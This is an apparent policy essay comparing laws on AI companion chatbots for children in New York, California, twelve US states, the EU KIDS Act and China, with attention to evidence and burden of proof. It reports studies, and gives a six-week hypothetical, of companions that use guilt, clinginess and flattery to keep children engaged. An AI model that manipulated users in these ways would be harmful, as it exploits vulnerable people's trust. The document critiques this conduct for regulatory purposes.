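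The legislature addressed some of these objections before it passed the bill. The final law omits the ban on first-person pronouns and the right for individuals to sue, both of which the Business Council had opposed. But it is stricter about flattery and sycophancy. It prohibits them altogether, while the version that CCIA criticised only prohibited chatbots from prioritising them over the user's safety. The earlier wording plainly allowed a chatbot to say "Good work on that essay", because such praise puts nobody in danger.

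Common Sense Media defends covering general-purpose assistants by saying that children often start with homework and move on to personal topics. It argues that they are then more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend than as output from a machine. The group doesn't measure this effect, but there are good reasons to include these assistants. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports a RAND finding that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots such as ChatGPT for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A law limited to products sold as companions would miss much of this use.

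The supporters' replies on vagueness are less convincing. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* quotes James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, as saying the bill sets "clear feature-based guardrails", and Kristen Gonzalez, its Senate sponsor, as saying it puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children". Neither remark explains what counts as flattery. Gonzalez's better argument is that the longer the state waits, the more children are open to exploitation. That supports acting on incomplete evidence, but a vague rule does not protect children any sooner than a precise one.

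The attorney general could solve much of the problem by publishing rules with examples of permitted and prohibited sentences. Without such rules, a company's safest course is to block minors or give them a chatbot that never praises them or asks how they are. Prosecutors would probably ignore a single "good work", but few companies would want to rely on that when the penalty could be $25,000 a message.

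### Disclosure and crisis protocols in twelve states

Most state laws on companions require much less. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026, including an earlier New York law. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help. Ten also require protections for minors, such as reasonable measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation.

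California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is typical. It requires companies to publish their crisis protocols. For users known to be minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, and reasonable measures against sexually explicit content (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a person (WSHU, 2025).

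These laws require little evidence from anyone. A company has to show that the notice appears and the protocol exists, but usually not that either works. Oregon and Hawaii come closer to requiring evidence that these measures work. Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practices when a user remains suicidal after receiving crisis resources, and Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. Connecticut's law is closer to New York's new one, since it prohibits companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

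Disclosure mainly addresses deception, so it could help a fourteen-year-old who believes a person is typing the replies. It does much less for someone like the lonely man, who already knows his companion is a program.

### California's risk assessments and audits

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot that children can use, a company must assess the risks to them and take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

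Unlike New York's law, Adam's Law defines the harms that it is meant to prevent. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), a "covered harm" is one of four things caused by a child's use of a companion chatbot:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
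- unlawful discrimination

The phrase "a reasonable child" could exclude the children most at risk. A message that most fourteen-year-olds would ignore might badly hurt one who is depressed, and a company could argue that the law does not cover that reaction. By contrast, New York's definition of deception explicitly includes "credulous and unthinking minors".

Businesses objected to California's approach too. A coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, wrote that defining harm is perhaps one of the most important and difficult tasks ahead. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper from a technology policy think tank, criticises chatbot bills in general for "nebulous definitions" of harm and for requiring age checks for all users. It recommends parental controls and targeted safeguards. Banning features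 lets legislators avoid defining harm, but New York's critics still want them to define flattery.

The company produces the main evidence. In its assessment, it must summarise how it tested for each covered harm, cite the research and public benchmarks it consulted, and name any outside experts who helped develop new tests. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify this. An independent auditor then checks whether the company has complied with the law, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's release if that is later, with further audits every two years.

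Companies can therefore favour themselves, as OpenAI can when it writes the guide and grades its own model. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its method, but this is little help if the method measures the wrong thing. The public will also see less than under earlier versions of the bill, which required auditors to send every report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual summary. Under the final law, the attorney general can request a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Parents will see a general safety policy on the company's website.

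Adam's Law has its own list of 14 behaviours, but companies only have to take "reasonable measures" to prevent them. Its wording is often narrower than New York's. It covers praise that is "disproportionate to the context", so "Good work on that essay" is allowed if the essay deserves it. It doesn't prohibit questions about emotions, but it does prohibit encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. "I'm glad you told me" might still be prohibited, because the list includes claiming to be capable of emotion. Memory between conversations is off by default for children, but the law exempts information needed for a child's safety, so the chatbot could take Monday's suicidal remark into account on Tuesday.

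California's law is stricter about time. It limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. New York's list has no time limit, so a company could let a teenager talk to a polite, impersonal chatbot for five hours every night without breaking the law.

### What evidence each approach demands

| | Disclosure and crisis protocols | New York's banned features | California's risk assessment |
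|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Notices and a protocol are in place | The user is an adult, or the chatbot lacks the features | It tested for covered harms, reduced the risks and passed on its records to an auditor |
| What the state must prove | A notice or protocol was missing | A banned feature reached a user whom the company had not established to be an adult | The company failed in one of its duties |
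| Is proof of harm necessary? | Generally not for the state | Not for a penalty | Not for the state, but a child who sues must have suffered actual harm |
| Who decides what is harmful | The legislature, in broad terms | The legislature, with additions by the attorney general | The legislature defines harm; the company first judges whether its product risks causing it |

Risk assessment adapts to new evidence more easily than a ban does. If a good trial found that chatbots with memory made teenagers lonelier, California's companies would have to consider that finding in their next assessment. New York's attorney general could interpret the ban narrowly if the trial found that memory helped teenagers, but could not remove it. However, the quality of an assessment depends on the research behind it, and no benchmark yet shows whether a warm chatbot will cause a fourteen-year-old to lose friends.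 Until such research exists, many assessments will depend on the company's own judgement.

The better approach therefore depends on the feature. A ban makes sense for behaviour that is dangerous and has little value to children, such as encouraging self-harm, secrecy or sexual role-play. Praise, memory and questions about feelings may help some children and harm others, so it makes more sense to assess them. California's law comes closer to this approach, but it would be stronger if it banned the most dangerous behaviour and let independent researchers see the assessments.

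New York's ban takes effect six months before most of California's new duties, which also gives researchers a chance to collect better evidence. They could survey teenagers in both states about their sleep, friendships and mood in December 2026 and again in June 2027, then compare how the answers changed. The comparison would fail if companies applied New York's rules to teenagers everywhere, which might be cheaper than running a separate version for one state.

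## The EU proposal on designs likely to create emotional dependency

Article 14 of the European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, a draft regulation on children's online safety published on 17 September 2026, would bar companions open to minors from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". This rule depends on the likely effect of a chatbot's behaviour, whereas New York's law prohibits specific behaviours with minors regardless of their effect. Four months before the proposal, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions. General laws might apply to some of them, such as the AI Act, which bans manipulation that causes "significant harm".

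The proposal is not yet law. In *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, the European Commission invited comments until 26 November 2026. The Commission will summarise them for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Both must agree on a text before it becomes law, and either could push for changes to Article 14.

### What Article 14 would require

According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, a company whose chatbot is open to minors would have four main duties:

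- It must avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependencies.
- By default, it may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where this is necessary for safety.
- It must assess the risks before release and continue to monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises are exempt from the monitoring.
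- If the chatbot is part of a social network, video platform or game, the company may not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and opting out must be easy.

The same duties would apply to companions and to "general conversational chatbots", so Article 14 would probably cover ChatGPT as well as Replika. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that the duties would apply unless the company has confirmed with an age check that the user is over 18. If the widower lived in France and chose not to prove his age, he would get the version meant for children. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce these duties.

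For AI companions, the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* relies mainly on design requirements. Its strictest age limits apply to social networks and video platforms, where children under 15 could not open an account on their own. In November 2025, Members of the European Parliament had called for a minimum age of 16 that would also apply to AI companions, with parental consent allowing access from 13, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. They may raise this again when they negotiate the final text.

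Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Her statement goes further than the wording Roeingh describes, which does not ban companionship or emotional engagement. Under that wording, a chatbot could still comfort a lonely teenager as long as its design was unlikely to make the teenager dependent on it.

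### One companion over six weeks

Roeingh gives the example of an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely the day before, says it missed them, and encourages them to come back when they feel misunderstood.

| Week | What happens | How the reply looks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She says she has nobody to eat lunch with, and the companion sympathises | Kind |
| 2 | It asks whether lunch has got any better | Thoughtful |
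| 3 | She returns after two days away, and it says it missed her | Friendly, though untrue |
| 4 | She says her mother doesn't understand her, and it invites her to come and talk whenever she feels that way | Supportive |
| 6 | She turns down a trip to the cinema to stay in and talk, and it says it will always be there for her | Reassuring |

The design behind these replies might break the rule on dependency. No single reply does, because one "I missed you" is unlikely to make anybody dependent, though New York's law would prohibit that sentence on its own as a claim to human feelings. The company built a companion that expresses longing, promises to be there and invites the girl back whenever she is unhappy, and the combination may teach her to turn to the app every time she has a bad day. The question in week 2 relies on an earlier conversation, so it would probably break the separate limit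 on memory.

The same first four weeks could also end well. In week 6 the girl might mention the cinema, and the app might say it sounds fun. She might then go, and open the app less often afterwards. An inspector who read only the first four weeks could not tell which outcome would follow. The likelihood that the design creates dependency depends on how often each outcome occurs, which can only be measured with data on many children.

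### How a provider might test for likely dependency

The company would first need to know what "likely" means. Suppose that 2% of children who use a plain chatbot for three months become dependent on it, compared with 3% of those who use a warmer version. Any given child would be unlikely to become dependent on the warmer version, but if a million children used it, about 10,000 more would become dependent than if they had used the plain one. A company could argue that the design is lawful because 97% of children do not become dependent, while a regulator could argue that it is unlawful because 10,000 extra cases are almost certain. The Parliament and the Council could prevent this dispute by specifying which meaning they intend. They could also specify whether a design that is safe for most 17-year-olds must be safe for 10-year-olds.

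The company would also need to define dependency. Roeingh thinks the grey area begins where regular use turns into reliance, for instance when a chatbot acts upset as the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. These are signs of a risky design, but they don't show whether the girl is dependent. To find out, the company could use the idea of emotional overreliance from the Taxonomy of Relational Risks and ask whether she has tried and failed to cut down, whom she would tell first about a problem, and whether she is sleeping and seeing friends.

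Before release, a company could test its companion with a program that plays a lonely 13-year-old over several simulated weeks. It would check how the companion responds when she says goodnight, mentions a new friend or stays away for a few days. The test costs little, exposes no child to the product and would catch a companion that sulks. Some real products do behave this way. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints of something the user would miss. In experiments with adults, these tactics made people stay longer. But a simulated child can't become dependent, so the test can't show how the companion's behaviour affects real children.

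Measuring the effect requires comparing groups of real children. With their parents' consent, the company could randomly give half of its new teenage users the warmer version and half the plain one, then survey them after three months. By the rule of thumb used for earlier trials, detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,900 teenagers per group. But the company would find it hard to justify giving children a design it suspects is harmful. It could more easily defend a trial that removes the "I missed you" messages for half of the teenagers who already use a companion.

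Because dependency develops over months, much of the useful evidence will arrive only after release. This makes the exemption for small companies a serious weakness. The EU generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, but a company with 40 staff can run an app with millions of users. Basing the exemption on number of users would make more sense, since that determines how many children a bad design can reach.

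Roeingh raises another possible gap. Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can make a chatbot agreeable and humanlike. This gap seems less serious because the duty covers system behaviours. A company whose model developed clingy behaviour in training would still have to prevent that behaviour towards minors.

### The dispute over memory

Memory helps make companions engaging. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, lists it among the features that lead people to treat a chatbot as a relationship. According to Roeingh, the proposal's explanatory text gives two reasons for limiting memory: it lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

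Remembering earlier conversations can also reveal danger, as when a child mentions suicidal thoughts one day and asks about medicines the next. The proposal has a safety exception that would cover this case, while New York's list has no such exception.

It is less clear how the exception would work when the danger builds up gradually. Suppose the girl says on Monday that she has given up swimming, on Thursday that she gave her guitar to her cousin, and on Sunday asks about painkillers. Giving away treasured things can be a warning sign of suicide, but children also give things away because they have lost interest in them. A company that stores only clearly alarming remarks will miss the pattern. To catch it, the company has to store remarks that seemed harmless at the time, which creates the kind of intimate record the limit is meant to prevent. Dependency, like this kind of danger, may be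 visible only across many conversations.

One compromise would be to keep the record separate from the companion. A safety program could read the girl's recent conversations and, if it detected a worrying pattern, instruct the companion to be careful with questions about medicines and to mention sources of help. The companion would never see the remark about the guitar, so it could not use that remark to seem closer to her. The company could delete the record after a month and bar its marketing staff from seeing it. The company would still hold sensitive information about a child, and because suicidal crises are rare, most of the program's warnings would probably be false alarms. Both problems are more tolerable if a warning only makes the companion more careful.

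The limit on memory would have drawbacks for children who are in no danger. It covers general-purpose chatbots, so a maths helper could not remember that a student struggles with fractions. A companion might ask a boy what his dad thinks a month after the boy told it that his father had died. Children who already use a companion with memory could also find that it no longer seems to know them, much as Replika's users did after the February 2023 update, so companies should warn them before the change. Whether the limit is worth these drawbacks is easier to test than most questions in this field, because researchers could switch memory off for a random half of users and see whether they become less dependent.

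China's rules of July 2026 also prohibit AI tools from inducing emotional dependence, but they apply to adults as well as minors. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene when users showed extreme emotions or addiction. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human operator to take over when someone talked of suicide, and a guardian's consent before minors could use emotional companionship services. This kind of monitoring could detect that the girl has started turning down invitations, while a chatbot that forgets each conversation could not. The drawback is that a company continually evaluates the feelings of everyone who confides in its product, including adults who never asked for protection.

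### Who has to prove what

The reasoning behind the KIDS Act comes largely from a report published two months before it. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had asked Jörg Fegert, a child psychiatrist, and Maria Melchior, an epidemiologist, to chair a Special Panel on child safety online. Tech Policy Press' *Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children* reported in July that their recommendations would be the basis for the Commission's legislation.

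Fegert and Melchior (2026), in *Child safety online*, argue that the burden of proof should fall on providers rather than on regulators, parents and children, and that children under 13 should have only restricted access until providers show that their services are safe by design. MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026) confirms that these services include AI companions. The co-chairs say that age limits "may be a necessary precautionary step" until services are shown to be safe or safe alternatives emerge. They acknowledge that most minors in countries with blanket bans on social media have found a way round them, though some have left risky services and now have more time for sport and seeing people.

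Fegert and Melchior group AI companions with social networks, video games and app stores under the term "social media+". This grouping is convenient for policy because all of these can take up time that a child would otherwise spend with friends, but it is riskier for interpreting evidence. An endless video feed and a companion that says it missed you may both keep a child up until midnight, but they do so in different ways, and a study of one provides little evidence about the other.

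The Commission says the KIDS Act also draws on consultations with children, parents and educators and on its 2026 Children's Online Experiences Research. Asking children is a good way to learn what they encounter and what upsets them, but it can't show that a particular design makes them dependent. The chatbot trials described earlier recruited adults or college students, so the case for Article 14 depends heavily on precaution.

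As with New York's list, precaution is easiest to justify for designs that children can easily do without, such as messages that make them feel guilty for logging off. It is much harder to justify for companions as a whole, because if the concern proved mistaken, the restrictions would have taken away something that comforts some lonely children.

Another argument for shifting the burden of proof is that it gives companies a financial reason to test their designs. They have the users, the logs and the ability to run trials, so they are in the best position to find out whether a design is harmful. Suppose a feature earns €10 million, a good trial costs €2 million, and there is an even chance that the trial will clear the feature. If critics have to prove harm, a company that skips the trial keeps the full €10 million, while one that runs it can expect €3 million. If the company has to show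 safety first, skipping the trial earns nothing, and running it is still worth €3 million. The children's rights group 5Rights welcomed the shift for a different reason, that families should not have to manage the risk themselves (5Rights Foundation, *EU says tech firms must prove safety before accessing children*).

As Roeingh describes it, Article 14 applies the principle only in part. A company must assess its own product and then monitor it, which is a weaker requirement than convincing someone else that the product is safe before any child can use it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, supports the proposal in its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) but wants the protections to be clearly defined and independently verified.

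### Lost benefits and the impossibility of proving safety

Precautionary restrictions can also cause harm. A therapist in TechRadar's *‘No wonder people are turning to it’* argues that banning companions could make loneliness worse, and the children with most to lose may be those with nobody else to talk to. Ambrose objects to sweeping bans and age restrictions because families differ in what they allow and children in what they need, so parental controls can fit each child better than one rule for everyone. A US bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026 takes roughly this approach.

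Parental controls would work well for a child whose parents know about the companion and talk to her about it. They do less for children whose parents are absent or unaware, who may be especially likely to depend on a companion. Strict controls can also show a hostile parent what a child has confided. These problems are a reason to offer parental controls in addition to safe defaults, and to limit what parents can read.

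The loss of benefits is a strong objection to banning companions but a weaker one to Article 14. The experiments with adults suggested that the comfort comes mainly from feeling heard. If so, a chatbot could comfort the girl by responding attentively to her account of lunch, without claiming to have missed her. The objection would be much stronger if a trial found that children were comforted only by companions that remembered them and professed affection, because removing these risky features would also remove the benefit.

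Critics can also point out that nobody can prove a product safe. If a company followed 3,000 children and none became dependent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 dependent children among a million users. A larger study would lower that upper limit but never bring it to zero. If "safe" means free of any risk, requiring companies to prove safety would amount to a ban.

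The best reply is to choose a tolerable risk in advance, as regulators do with medicines, which they approve when the benefits outweigh the known harms. The EU could require, for example, that a companion raise the rate of dependency by no more than half a percentage point compared with a plain chatbot. A trial could test whether a companion meets that limit, but choosing the limit is a value judgement. If about 2% of children became dependent on the plain chatbot, the trial would need roughly 12,500 children per group by the same rule of thumb. A start-up could not run a trial that large, though OpenAI could, so a strict burden of proof might leave children with only the largest companies' products. Testing common features once, in independent studies that every company could use, would reduce this problem.

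EU law may also make the evidence harder to collect. Goutbeek (2026), writing for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, points out that many of the harms occur in private conversations, and that studying them clinically would make the chatbot a medical device, subject to much stricter rules. If the EU wants companies to show that their companions are safe, it should give both the companies and independent researchers a lawful way to run the necessary trials.
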